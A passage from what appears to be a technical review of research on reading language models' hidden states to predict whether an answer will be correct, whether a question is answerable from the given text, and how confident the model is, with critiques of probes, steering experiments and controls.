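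The direction that separates known from unknown facts hardly worked on GSM8K, where each problem takes several steps. For the largest model its AUROC was 0.499, which is no better than chance. Directions trained and tested on the same dataset worked reasonably well for all the datasets, including GSM8K. The hidden states therefore do contain information about success in mathematics, but it lies along a different direction.

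### Replies of "I don't know"

Some of the models replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt urged them to answer in a set format. These questions scored lower on the correctness direction than questions the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction also measures confidence.

The training may have contributed to this result, because the researchers counted "I don't know" as an incorrect answer, so these replies helped determine the average state for incorrect answers. As with the refusals in Yeh and Li's study, a low score may also partly reflect that the model is about to decline. Repeating the analysis with a direction trained only on attempted answers would separate these possibilities.

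Individual cases fit the confidence interpretation. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers to the birth-year questions, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, while the one for the actor Jim Carter had one of the lowest. The score was also high for A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, although the model answered 1892 and he was born in 1882. A model probably has many facts about Milne, so its state may look like that of a model about to answer correctly.

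### Mathematics, code and human difficulty

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems instead of transferring probes trained on trivia. The probes take as input the hidden state at one of the last tokens of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Some predict the success rate over repeated attempts, and others predict a single outcome, such as whether the most common of five answers is correct.

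On math problems, most probes had AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.85. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B answering each problem once, the probe scored 0.79, compared with 0.68 for a TF-IDF classifier and 0.67 for problem length. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, length alone (0.73) did better than the linear probe (0.68). On programming problems, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.91, though TF-IDF came close in several cases and beat the probe for one model.

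Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether a probe that predicts a model's success is detecting what people find hard. They used problems from a mathematics competition for school students, with difficulty ratings based on the students' results. They trained one probe to predict the human rating and another to predict the model's success rate, and measured each with a rank correlation. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with three settings for how long it reasons. The accuracy and AUROC columns come from other mathematics problems.

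| Reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC for success | Correlation, success rate | Correlation, human difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

Probes predicted human difficulty ratings from the hidden states more accurately than they predicted the model's own success rate. But the probe trained on the model's successes predicted its failures better than the human ratings did at every setting. The difference between human difficulty and difficulty for the model grew with more reasoning. At the high setting, GPT-OSS solved more of the problems that students find hard, but it still wrote its longest solutions for them.

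The probes for success became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer, possibly because the outcome then depends more on what the model writes after the prompt. This would fit the results of Filbry and colleagues, whose models updated their beliefs much more accurately after written reasoning. But the size of the decline is uncertain. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS's success rates from only five attempts per problem, and there is little variation to predict when a model nearly always succeeds. The AUROC column averages three test sets, one of which has only 30 problems, and the model failed just two of those at the high setting. A small nonlinear probe also scored 0.76 at that setting, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe, although it was much worse at predicting success rates.

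The probes were still accurate enough to help choose between models. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one probe for each of five model configurations and sent each problem to the configuration with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS at its high setting at about 70% lower cost. That saving is based on output costs and excludes the cost of running each model over the prompt to obtain its hidden state.

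### A score that needs no training

All these probes need graded or repeatedly sampled answers for training. Chen and colleagues instead use the model's "Yes" probability, which needs no training, and take a weighted average of it over several layers and token positions. The weights decrease with distance from the last layer and last token in proportion to exp(−d²), where d is the number of steps away, so about 97% of the weight falls on the last two layers and last two tokens.

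The result, called Internal Confidence, had average AUROCs of 0.60 for Phi-3, 0.64 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.67 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen across TriviaQA, science questions and GSM8K. Using only the last layer and token gave 0.60, 0.56 and 0.61, so averaging across layers and tokens helped the two larger models and made no difference for Phi-3.

On GSM8K, Internal Confidence took 0.3 seconds per question with the Qwen model and scored 0.668, while semantic entropy took 152 seconds and scored 0.600. In the paper's table, the probability of the complete answer scored higher than both, at 0.685, and took 25 seconds, although the paper describes Internal Confidence as the best method in this comparison. The researchers also adapted an entropy score to work before the answer. It reached 0.664 without asking the model to judge itself, so the self-assessment in Internal Confidence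 added little on mathematics.

Internal Confidence is also poorly calibrated. With Qwen on TriviaQA, it differed from accuracy by an average of 26.5 percentage points. It is useful for ranking questions when no training data exist, but it is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an answer is correct.

### Reading the first output token

In *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the classifiers use the hidden state at the first output token, slightly later than the end of the prompt. The difference can matter because the first token may already be part of the answer, such as the letter of the chosen option on a multiple-choice question or the start of a name on a trivia question.

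Liu and colleagues tested six models on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, without supporting text. They report that the classifiers predict correctness with about 75% accuracy. The table compares this figure with a baseline of always choosing the more common outcome, using averages of the paper's per-model results.

| | Classifier | Always the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|
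| TriviaQA | 74% | 63% |
| MMLU | 74% | 62% |

On TriviaQA, the gain over the baseline was 5 points for Gemma 2 and 21 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.77 on TriviaQA and from 0.58 to 0.74 on MMLU. These are no better than the scores Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues obtained before their models produced any output, though the two studies used different models and classifiers.

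### Recognizing hard questions

Correctness probes can score well without detecting anything about a particular answer. Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 50 hard ones with 50% accuracy. On average, it gives 70 correct answers, 45 of them to easy questions, and 30 wrong answers, 5 of them to easy questions. A probe that only separates easy from hard questions would have an AUROC of 0.74.

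A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt can at best predict the model's success rate on that prompt. If the model answers the same prompt twice and gets it right only once, both answers follow the same hidden state, so the probe must give them the same score. Such a probe should therefore recognize questions that are hard for this model. But it may instead detect features that correlate with difficulty in one dataset, such as length or subject, and these may be just as easy to measure without access to the model.

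*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) examines this problem with readings taken slightly later, when two answers to the same question have begun to differ. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is a looped transformer with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The questions are synthetic logic puzzles, each with some facts and rules and a statement to judge as true, false or unknown.

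Earlier versions of the study stopped reading just before the line with the final answer, but Kirin found that 56% of the usable answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. The new version reads the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and excludes answers that have already stated a conclusion by that point. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the eventual answer is correct.

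| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the tokens written so far | 0.515 |
| TF-IDF classifier on the same text | 0.641 |
| Number of proof steps and length of the prompt | 0.686 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa, a language model trained to read the same text | 0.770 |

The probe was much better than token confidence. But two simple facts about the question accounted for much of its score, and DeBERTa, using only the visible text, did as well as the probe. The test included only 45 wrong answers, so small differences between the scores mean little.

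Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions, all fairly difficult, and fixed the analysis in advance. Token confidence combined with facts about the question scored 0.681, almost the same as the hidden states alone (0.683). Using everything together scored 0.734, which is 0.053 higher than 0.681 (interval −0.006 to 0.109). Adding only the hidden state at the end of the prompt raised the 0.681 to 0.709. So for these puzzles, the probe got little from the prompt's hidden state beyond how hard the question was.

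Comparing a correct and a wrong answer to the same question controls for difficulty. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, but a TF-IDF classifier on the same text did so in 75%. Both seem to detect how soon the model will commit to an answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in 78%, and the probe did better than chance only in those pairs.

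The result may be specific to this task and model. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 53% of pairs on GSM8K, and in 57% with a closely related version of Ouro. Neither figure differs reliably from chance. The study gives little reason to think that hidden states reveal an individual mistake before the text does, but it supports the simpler finding that a probe can detect differences in difficulty between questions.

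### Changing the evidence for the same question

The equivalent of Kirin's comparison for missing evidence is to keep the question the same and change the supporting text. A probe that only recognizes hard questions could not distinguish the versions. The comparison can be made at the end of the prompt because each version of the text produces a different hidden state there.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with TriviaQA. They gave models the correct passage, a version with the right answer replaced by a wrong one, or a passage from another question. They then calculated a score from two quantities, without training a probe. The first is how closely the answer's hidden states resemble the parts of the passage that the model attended to. The second is how much the feed-forward blocks, which store much of what the model learned in training, change its predictions. The score is the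 first minus a scaled version of the second, so it is high when the answer relies on the passage and not on memory.

The score was higher for the correct passage than for the false one in 79% of cases, averaged over four models, and higher than for the irrelevant one in 84%. The models' stated confidence was higher for the correct passage than for the false one in only about 20% of cases. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because ties count as failures, as when a model states 100% confidence both times. The stated confidence therefore rarely changed in the right direction, but this doesn't show that the models were usually more confident with the false passage.

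This score is an average over the tokens of the complete answer, so it can't be used as a warning before the model answers. It also worked here by comparing two passages for the same question. A system with only one passage would need a threshold for what counts as a low score.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* removes evidence from prompts about future events, mainly using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to make forecasts. Removing an influential source often changed the forecast but left the written reasoning unchanged. Probes on the model's activations tracked the changes much better than the written reasoning did and predicted their direction in 84% of cases.

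The meaning of the 84% depends on how often forecasts rose and fell. If 80% of the removals lowered the forecast, always predicting a fall would be right 80% of the time. The test measures whether a source influenced the forecast, and a model can rely heavily on an incorrect source. The test doesn't show that the remaining evidence was insufficient or that the new forecast was worse.

The study also made the model answer before reasoning. One pass over the prompt was usually enough to recover the answer the model would later give and its confidence in it. When the distribution of these early answers was narrow, reasoning was unlikely to change the result, and skipping it saved 30 to 47% of the tokens without lowering accuracy.

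This seems to conflict with the finding that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from the prompt, but the difference in tasks may explain it. A forecast mostly depends on how the model weighs sources already in the prompt, whereas a hard mathematics problem needs intermediate results that the model has not yet calculated. A probe at the end of the prompt should therefore work better for forecasts.

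### Where predicted entropy and predicted correctness separate

High entropy limits how often a model can be right, but a model with low entropy can still be wrong every time. Predicted entropy is therefore a reasonable warning of error when it is high, but weaker evidence that the answer is right when it is low.

An invented set of 100 questions shows how much this costs.

| | Low entropy | High entropy |
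|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 30 |

A probe that always identified the entropy level correctly would have an AUROC of only 0.79 for predicting correctness. If the ten consistent errors had high entropy instead, its AUROC would be 0.92. Better training could not close this gap, because the probe already predicts the entropy level perfectly.

Consistent errors are sometimes called high-certainty hallucinations. They include the 41 "biased" questions among van Buuren's 400. The number in his experiment may be higher, because that group contains only questions that the model always got right with the full paragraph. The rate will differ for other models and questions. It also depends on the definition, since allowing one different answer in ten will count more cases than requiring all ten to agree.

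A probe trained on correctness could catch these errors, because its training labels mark them as wrong. But it would fail if the hidden states look the same for true and false claims that the model has learned. Mistral's high score for Milne's birth year and the link between low scores and "I don't know" both suggest that this happens. A direct test would be to use only questions on which all the sampled answers agree, and check whether the probe still scores correct answers higher than wrong ones. An entropy probe should do no better than chance on that test.

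GPT-4o mini answers the Broncos question correctly from memory, but it gives the same wrong answer each time to the question about "AFC". An accurate entropy probe would predict low entropy for both questions and so give no warning. A sufficiency probe would detect missing evidence for both. Only a correctness probe could distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one.

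## Tests of what the probes read and whether the model uses it

Whether a probe could tell the Broncos answer from the one about "AFC" depends on what it has learned to detect. A high score could come from differences between prompts that are unrelated to evidence or truth, and each kind of difference needs its own control.

| What the probe may be reading | How this could happen | A control that would expose it |
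|---|---|---|
| Wording or format | Prompts with one label come from another source or are longer | Train a classifier on the text alone, or change the evidence and keep everything else the same |
| Output confidence | The hidden state determines how sure the model is of its next token | Check whether the probe still predicts errors among cases with equal confidence |
| Question difficulty | Hard questions produce more errors | Compare versions of the same question, or see whether the probe predicts another model's errors equally well |

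None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information, which takes experiments that change the hidden state.

### When format explains a perfect score

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B 250 deductive, 250 inductive and 250 abductive problems. The deductive problems, from LogiQA 2.0, require applying rules to a passage. The inductive problems are science questions from ARC-Challenge. The abductive problems, from αNLI, ask which of two hypotheses better explains two observations. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last input token identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

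Each kind of reasoning came from its own dataset, so the probe could tell them apart just by identifying the dataset. One difference between the datasets is that αNLI problems have two answer options and the others have four. A probe limited to the two four-option datasets was still almost perfect, so it must have used other differences too.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict each hidden state from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

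But the method guaranteed the fall to chance. The dataset and the kind of reasoning are the same label here, so subtracting what one predicts also subtracts what the other predicts. The result would have been the same even if the model had completely distinct representations of deduction and induction, so it isn't evidence that the model lacks them.

The 100% score is therefore no evidence that the model represents kinds of reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show that the model lacks such representations. Separating the explanations would require problems of all three kinds in the same format and on the same subjects. Uyar's study of missing evidence comes closer by keeping the question the same and changing its context, although the wording still revealed part of the difference.

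### How much of a probe's score is output confidence

The probability a model assigns to its most likely next token already helps predict errors. A token given 95% is usually right, while one given 20% is often wrong. A probe that only recovered this probability from the hidden state would predict errors quite well, but software can read the same number directly from the output.

*Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much of a probe's success this explains. The probe predicts the model's loss on each token of a text. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.61.

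The measure is a partial rank correlation. In effect, it tests whether a higher probe score still goes with a higher loss among tokens on which the model was equally confident. The calculation converts all values to ranks, uses regression to predict both the probe score and the loss from confidence, and correlates the parts the regression can't predict. The results below are for the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Each row adds one control to those above it.

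| Control added | Correlation between probe score and loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.549 |
| Highest next-token probability | 0.283 |
| Length of the hidden-state vector | 0.282 |
| Next-token entropy | 0.196 |

Confidence alone accounted for about half of the correlation. A later version of the paper gives a correlation of 0.514 before the controls and 0.289 after. Across 13 models, controlling for confidence and vector length removed an average of 58% of the correlation, with a range of 21% to 76%.

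Carmichael also trained a small network to predict the loss from the final-layer hidden state and added its predictions to the controls. At layer 8 of GPT-2, this reduced the partial correlation from 0.288 to 0.140. So the middle layers seem to contain some information about errors that the network could not recover from the last layer.

These results affect how to interpret the scores of correctness probes. Comparing a probe's AUROC with that of a confidence score, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did with stated confidence, shows which predicts errors better on its own, but not whether the probe adds information beyond the model's output probabilities.

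### Why some models keep the extra signal

The correlation that remained after the controls varied greatly between models. Six configurations of Pythia, a family of research models trained in nearly the same way on nearly the same text, had partial correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. Three training runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had partial correlations of about 0.10.

The signal was present early in training in both models that Carmichael followed over time. By the end of training, it had fallen from 0.315 to 0.246 in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia and from 0.297 to 0.106 in the 24-layer, 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, although the larger model predicted text better.

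Carmichael concludes that, within one training procedure, the architecture determines whether the signal survives, but the evidence is limited. The two low-scoring Pythia models both have 24 layers and 16 heads, and no other Pythia model has either, so the comparison can't show which of the two matters, if either. The reported p-value of 0.036 is 1/28, the smallest possible when two of eight configurations form the low group, and it is valid only if that pair was chosen before seeing the scores. Training also matters. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector length, but their partial correlations were 0.313 and 0.093.

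The practical difference is smaller than these correlations suggest. In one test, Carmichael counted tokens with above-median loss as errors, so half of all tokens were errors. The probe and the confidence score flagged the same share of tokens. The table gives the percentage of all errors that only the probe flagged.

| Model | Partial correlation | 10% of tokens flagged | 20% of tokens flagged |
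|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 11.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.288 | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | 9.7% | 12.0% |

With GPT-2, a random score would catch 8.1% of the errors at the lower flag rate and 13.0% at the higher one, because random flags also land on some errors that confidence misses. The probe gained only 2.7 and 1.9 percentage points over chance. When each method flagged 10% of tokens, the Llama 3.1 8B probe caught about as many extra errors as the Qwen 2.5 7B probe, despite its much lower correlation.

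A high loss is also different from a wrong answer. A sentence can continue in many acceptable ways, and the loss is high whenever the writer chose one to which the model gave a low probability. On fluent false statements from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe's AUROCs for three models were 0.50, 0.57 and 0.56, little better than chance. GPT-4o mini's confident expansion of "AFC" looks like an error of this kind.

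### Separating difficulty from error

Difficulty is harder to control for than confidence because no single number measures it. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) trained probes to predict whether models would solve mathematics problems, and found that the probes' scores correlated with the problems' rated difficulty. But difficulty ratings made for people miss some of what makes a problem hard for a particular model. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted a model's failures better than human ratings did.

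Another model's results on the same questions would be a better control. If a probe on one model predicts a second model's failures about as well as it predicts the first's, it probably reads something that makes the questions hard in general. If it predicts only the first model's failures, it reads something more specific, such as a gap in what that model learned.

Tests of probes for missing evidence can control for question difficulty by changing the text but not the question. Tests of probes for correctness have no equivalent control at the end of the prompt. In Kirin's comparison partway through the reasoning, a text classifier predicted correctness as well as the probe did.

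### Testing a probe on other kinds of unanswerable question

A probe that relies on the quirks of one dataset should do worse on another. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested this for answerability with Gemma 2, a Google model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set, here about 131,000. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognizable concept, so a feature for "this can't be answered" might work on any kind of question.

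The researchers used 2,000 SQuAD examples to find the features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. At layer 31, the best single features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, and linear probes on the full hidden state were about 90% accurate. They then applied both to other datasets without retraining.

| Test questions | What makes a question unanswerable | Result |
|---|---|---|
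| IDK, short passages in the style of SQuAD | The passage lacks the fact, such as the place of an arrest | The best feature matched the probe |
| Equations | A variable has no value | Several features and the probe did well |
| Ages of celebrities | The model doesn't know the person | Some features did fairly well, the probe badly |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | The passage belongs to a similar question | The features did badly |

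The celebrity questions all lack the information needed to answer them and differ only in what the model remembers about the person. One prompt mentions the actor Gerard Butler and another mentions Tania Scott, and both ask for the person's age without giving it. A probe that detects insufficient text should fail to separate these prompts, so its poor result here does not count against it.

The BoolQ result is more of a problem because the text really does lack the answer. At layer 20, Heindrich and colleagues found features that worked well for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. So the hidden states contained usable information about several kinds of unanswerable question, but searching with examples of one kind did not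 find the features that worked for the others.

### Choosing a direction by steering

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, had more success with a single direction. Their prompts told the model to write "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer. The method has four steps:

1. Average the hidden states of unanswerable prompts and subtract the average for answerable ones. Do this at every layer and at each of the fixed tokens that follow the user's message, which gives many candidate directions.
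2. Take a separate set of prompts and add each candidate to the model's hidden state at the layer and position it came from. Adding a vector in this way is called steering.
3. Keep the candidate that makes "un", the first token of "unanswerable", most likely.
4. Score a new prompt by how far its hidden state lies along that direction, and call the question unanswerable if the score passes a threshold.

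Step 1 is the difference-in-means method, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used for correctness. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (1, 4) for unanswerable prompts and (3, 1) for answerable ones. The difference is v = (−2, 3), which has length √13, or 3.61. The score in step 4 is

h · v / |v|

so the two averages score 2.77 and −0.83. A new prompt with hidden state (2, 2) scores 0.55. With a threshold of 1, the method would call its question answerable.

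Step 3 ranks the candidates by the average of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "un" after steering. Researchers more often choose the layer where a probe classifies best. Choosing by steering favors a direction that makes the model decline, so the score may partly detect a coming refusal rather than a judgment about the passage. The selected layers were near the middle of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B.

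The researchers compared the direction with a logistic-regression classifier on four datasets: SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions, MuSiQue and RepLiQA (whose documents do not appear on the web). Both methods did better than asking the model to say when it couldn't answer. The F1 scores average the results for answerable and unanswerable questions.

| | Direction | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the training dataset, Llama | 83.7 | 86.5 |
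| F1 on the training dataset, Gemma | 82.4 | 87.8 |
| Average fall in unanswerable questions caught on other datasets | 7.4% | 30.2% |

The classifier was slightly better on the dataset it came from, but the direction transferred better to three of the four datasets, with average F1 scores 1.8 to 11.9 points higher. On the fourth, MuSiQue, the classifier led by 8.4 to 12.2 points. MuSiQue is the dataset most like a search that finds only part of the evidence, because its unanswerable prompts may still contain some of the facts a question needs.

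Part of the classifier's large fall may come from its threshold. If every score shifts upward on a new dataset, the old threshold will misclassify many prompts even when the ranking is still good. Lavi and colleagues found such shifts for their direction. After they reset its threshold with labeled examples from each new dataset, its F1 was only 2.6% lower on average than that of a direction derived from that dataset. They did not reset the classifier's threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would give a fairer comparison.

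The shifts were larger for questions that have no clear answer anywhere, such as matters of opinion. On SelfAware, a dataset of such questions, F1 was between 46 and 57 with the old thresholds and between 71 and 79 with new ones. On questions that contain a false assumption, new thresholds raised F1 only to about 60.

The researchers also examined 100 misclassified prompts and attributed 53 of the errors to the direction and 26 to wrong labels. In 12 of the 50 answerable prompts, the passage contained the answer but didn't clearly connect it to the question. A method that only checked whether the answer appeared in the text would have classified these prompts as answerable, while this one classified them as unanswerable. The sample is small, but it suggests that the direction responds to more than the presence of a likely answer.

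### What steering changes

Researchers can also use steering to test whether a direction affects the model's behavior. Lavi and colleagues added the selected direction to the hidden state at different strengths and measured how often the models declined to answer, averaging the results over the datasets.

| Steering | Declined when unanswerable | Declined when answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly toward "unanswerable" | 96.8% | 95.2% |
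| Strongly away from it | 19.4% | 2.0% |

The direction influences whether the models decline, but pushing them along it also made them refuse almost every question that the passage did answer. A direction that simply made the word "unanswerable" more likely could have the same effect. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model normally decides to refuse by assessing the evidence. The erasure test on Flan-UL2 has a similar limitation.

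When the researchers pushed in the opposite direction, the models still declined to answer more often when the passage lacked the answer. Either some information about missing evidence reaches the output by another route, or the push was too weak to cancel it.

The measured effect is probably somewhat inflated, because Lavi and colleagues measured it on the same validation examples they used to choose the direction. With effects this large, new examples would be unlikely to change the conclusion. The main experiment also lacks a comparison with a random direction of the same length. That comparison would show how much any disturbance makes the model decline to answer, and whether GPT-4o mini, which judged the replies, mistook garbled text for refusals.

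Sahoo and colleagues compared their chosen direction with 20 random ones when they steered Qwen3-14B from one kind of reasoning toward another. Accuracy recovery, their measure of success, was 40.0% with the chosen direction and averaged 31.7% with the random ones. Without this comparison, the 40.0% might have looked like a real effect. Their p-value of 0.286 is 6/21, which means that five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one.

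### Neurons that spread out the probabilities

Entropy neurons change how confident a model's output is but hardly affect which token ranks as most likely. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues explain how they work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). A neuron here is one unit in a feed-forward block that adds a fixed vector to the hidden state in proportion to its activity.

Before the model computes its token scores, it rescales the final hidden state to a standard size. Entropy neurons in the last layer add to the hidden state along directions that the output matrix W maps almost to zero, so the addition has little direct effect on any token's score. But it makes the hidden state larger, so the rescaling step shrinks the rest of the hidden state more. This moves all the token scores closer together, as raising the temperature does.

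For example, token scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, with an entropy of 0.44 nats. Halving the scores gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with an entropy of 0.83 nats. The order of the tokens is the same, so a system that always picks the most likely one would write the same text, while one that samples would give more varied answers.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons in GPT-2 at their average activity and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the measurement with the rescaling factor held constant. This made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it greatly reduced the effect of fixing the six entropy neurons, so most of that effect came through the rescaling. They found similar neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2.

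The paper also describes token frequency neurons, which move the model's output probabilities toward or away from the tokens' frequencies in general text. This also affects confidence, because a very uncertain model tends to predict common tokens.

In one case study, the prompt contained a repeated sequence, so the model could predict the next token by copying from the first occurrence. The entropy neurons raised the entropy of these predictions. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as hedging, since a very confident prediction produces a high loss in training when it is wrong.

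These experiments measure next-token entropy in ordinary text and do not vary the evidence for an answer, but they show that a model can adjust its entropy separately from its choice of token. A final-layer probe could therefore predict entropy by reading the directions that these neurons write to, without detecting anything about the supporting text. Activating the neurons would also make wrong answers less uniform without making the right answer the most likely one.

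### Acting on a predicted error

Luo and colleagues tested whether a warning from a probe helps a model correct itself. In their system, a "student" model pauses while solving a mathematics problem and writes several questions about its reasoning. A "teacher", usually the same model, answers one of them, and the student rewrites the step. Before the teacher replies, the probe uses the final-layer hidden states from before and after each question to predict the chance that the solution will end up correct.

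The probes' Brier scores improved from 0.157 for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.121 for the 14-billion-parameter version. The larger model's probe wasn't necessarily better, because the larger model also solved more problems, which by itself tends to lower a Brier score.

The system intervened when the lowest prediction among the sampled questions was 0.6 or less. In one version, it used the probe only after a separate reward model, trained to grade steps in mathematical solutions, had given a step a low score. A case counts as wrong in the table if the student's most common answer without intervention was wrong.

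| When the system intervened | Cases | Share that were wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores from the reward model and probe | 539 | 51.4% | +0.22 |
| Low score from the probe, checked at regular intervals | 1,233 | 29.7% | −1.31 |
| At regular intervals, without the probe (MATH-500 only) | 1,686 | 21.1% | −0.35 |

Much of the system's success in finding wrong solutions seems to come from the reward model, since the share was far lower with the probe alone. The paper's text gives an even lower probe-only figure, 17%.

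The gain in the first row is near zero because two effects cancel out. Weighted by the number of cases, the paper's results show an average gain of 7.4 points on the 277 wrong cases and an average loss of 7.4 points on the 262 correct ones. If those effects held and 80% of the selected cases were wrong, accuracy would rise by about 4.4 points. Better detection would therefore help, but even perfect detection would raise accuracy on the wrong cases by only 7.4 points.

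Some of both changes would probably appear if the student tried again without a question. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting it right five times out of five. When it does, its measured accuracy on that problem will fall by 20 points, on average, in the next set of attempts. A comparison group that got new attempts but no questions would show how much of the change comes from the intervention.

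A teacher identical to the student also adds no information that the student lacked. Luo and colleagues tried the 14-billion-parameter model as a teacher for the smallest student. Compared with the student teaching itself, the results were worse with interventions at regular intervals and slightly better with the more selective version. The outcome could be different when a document is missing, because fetching it gives the model a fact it did not have.

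### What decoding, transfer and steering establish

Decoding a label from the hidden states shows that something in them correlates with the label, and the controls narrow down what it could be. A probe that also works on a new dataset can't depend entirely on cues found only in the old one, but it may depend on a cue that both share. For example, the unanswerable prompts in Natural Questions and MuSiQue contain a substitute paragraph, which may fit the question less well in several ways besides lacking the answer.

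Steering shows that changing the hidden state along a direction can change the output. It doesn't show that missing evidence normally affects the output through the same direction, because a researcher can push the hidden state further than any real prompt would.

Activation patching could connect these findings. A researcher would run the Super Bowl question with the full paragraph and again without the sentence that names the theme. In the second run, they would replace only the part of the hidden state that lies along the unanswerability direction, using its value from the first run. If the model declined to answer without this replacement but attempted an answer with it, that part of the hidden state would carry the effect of the deleted sentence. Deleting an irrelevant sentence of the same length would again serve as a control.

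## Confidence stated or trained before answering

Besides using a separate probe, researchers can ask the model itself how likely it is to succeed, or train it to give a better estimate.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". To make the training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were correct, for example, they put the question in the training set 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They added a small output layer that reads the last token of the question, and trained it together with the rest of the model.

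On new TriviaQA questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 and was well calibrated. The same version, trained only on trivia, also separated arithmetic problems the model would solve from those it wouldn't (AUROC 0.93), but its estimates were poorly calibrated there (Brier score 0.194). Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training lowered the Brier score on arithmetic to 0.042.

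The researchers also tried answer entropy, estimated from 200 samples per question. On programming problems it became less useful as the models got larger, because larger models wrote many different programs that were all correct. Grouping equivalent programs might have reduced this problem, but the researchers didn't do so. P(IK) avoids the problem because its labels depend only on how many answers are correct.

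### Adding source text

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on questions without supporting text, then tested it with supporting text added. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) on TriviaQA, and shorter articles raised it more, perhaps because the answer is easier to find in them.

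The articles could have raised P(IK) just by being on the right subject. To test this, the researchers would have needed to delete the answer from each article and keep the rest. Their tests with hints for school mathematics problems provide a partial control. P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of a correct solution, and it fell when the hint belonged to a different problem. P(IK) was lower for hints with faulty reasoning than for correct hints, but the faulty hints still partly misled the model.

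These tests also don't show whether P(IK) changed by the right amount. A rise from 18% to 78% is accurate only if the model's success rate rises by about as much, and Kadavath and colleagues didn't compare the two changes.

### Training on different amounts of evidence

Li and colleagues made that comparison central to their method, SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation). It has four steps:

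1. Create several evidence states for each problem by including different parts of its evidence.
2. Have a frozen model answer ten times from each state. The fraction of correct answers is the success rate, p̂.
3. Give the same state to a second copy of the model and tell it to choose between "A", answer now, and "S", seek more information. The confidence c is the probability of A when only these two letters are possible.
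4. Train the second copy so that c matches p̂.

If a and s are the model's scores for the two letters, the confidence is

c = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(s))

and the training loss is

L = −p̂ log c − (1 − p̂) log(1 − c)

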